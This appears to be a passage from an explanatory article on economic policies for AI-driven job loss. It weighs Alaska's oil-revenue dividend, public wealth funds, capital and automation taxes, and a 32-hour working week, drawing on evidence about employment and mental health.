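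Alaska has had such a fund since 1976. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid almost every resident a dividend each year since 1982, most recently between about $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2018 that the dividend had not reduced overall employment but had increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. This evidence is better than a trial's in one respect, because almost everyone in the state gets the money and expects to keep getting it, but the payments are far too small to live on.

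To pay every American adult $1,000 a month, a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $81 trillion, more than all the companies on American stock exchanges were worth at the end of 2025. A government could build a smaller fund gradually, for example through Altman's levy. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, whose work Common Wealth Canada's *Common Wealth Speaker Series* recommends, has suggested that when companies first sell shares to investors, they put a portion of their shares into a public trust that would pay everyone a dividend.

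Public ownership does not entirely remove Bryson's worry that the payments could stop. In 2016 Alaska's governor, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The fund was still there, but residents got $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,000.

Taxes on capital could finance either cash payments or a fund. Unlike cash payments or a fund, a tax on automation would give companies a reason to keep more of their workers, so it is the closest of these policies to Hinton's general view that regulation should change what is profitable. However, he has not proposed it in his best-known interviews as a remedy for job losses.

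### A shorter working week

Sanders prefers a remedy that would keep people in work. In October 2025 he published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, according to his office's *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That number deserves little weight, since Fortune notes that it came partly from ChatGPT estimates. But the report's remedies don't depend on it. They include a 32-hour work week without loss of pay, which Sanders had already proposed in a 2024 bill.

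A shorter week fits Hinton's concern about dignity better than a basic income does, and people may need very little work to get its mental health benefits. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used survey data on about 70,000 British people to track mental health as people moved between unemployment and jobs with different hours. Moving from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week reduced the risk of mental health problems by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further improvement. Some of that reduction may not come from the job, because people who find work may already be recovering for other reasons.

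A four-day week at the same pay raises the hourly cost of labor. A worker who gets $1,000 for 40 hours costs her employer $25 an hour. If she gets the same pay for 32 hours, she costs $31.25 an hour, which makes AI a more attractive replacement. This matters less if she gets as much done in four days. After a six-month British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 companies continued with a four-day week, and their revenue had generally held steady during the trial. But these companies had volunteered, and an employer whose staff do the same work in less time has no need to hire anyone else.

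A shorter working week can keep employers' costs down or spread the work among more people, but it can't fully do both. Governments could avoid this trade-off by using taxes on capital to subsidise short-hours jobs. That would cost less than paying people's whole income, and people would still have colleagues and something to do.
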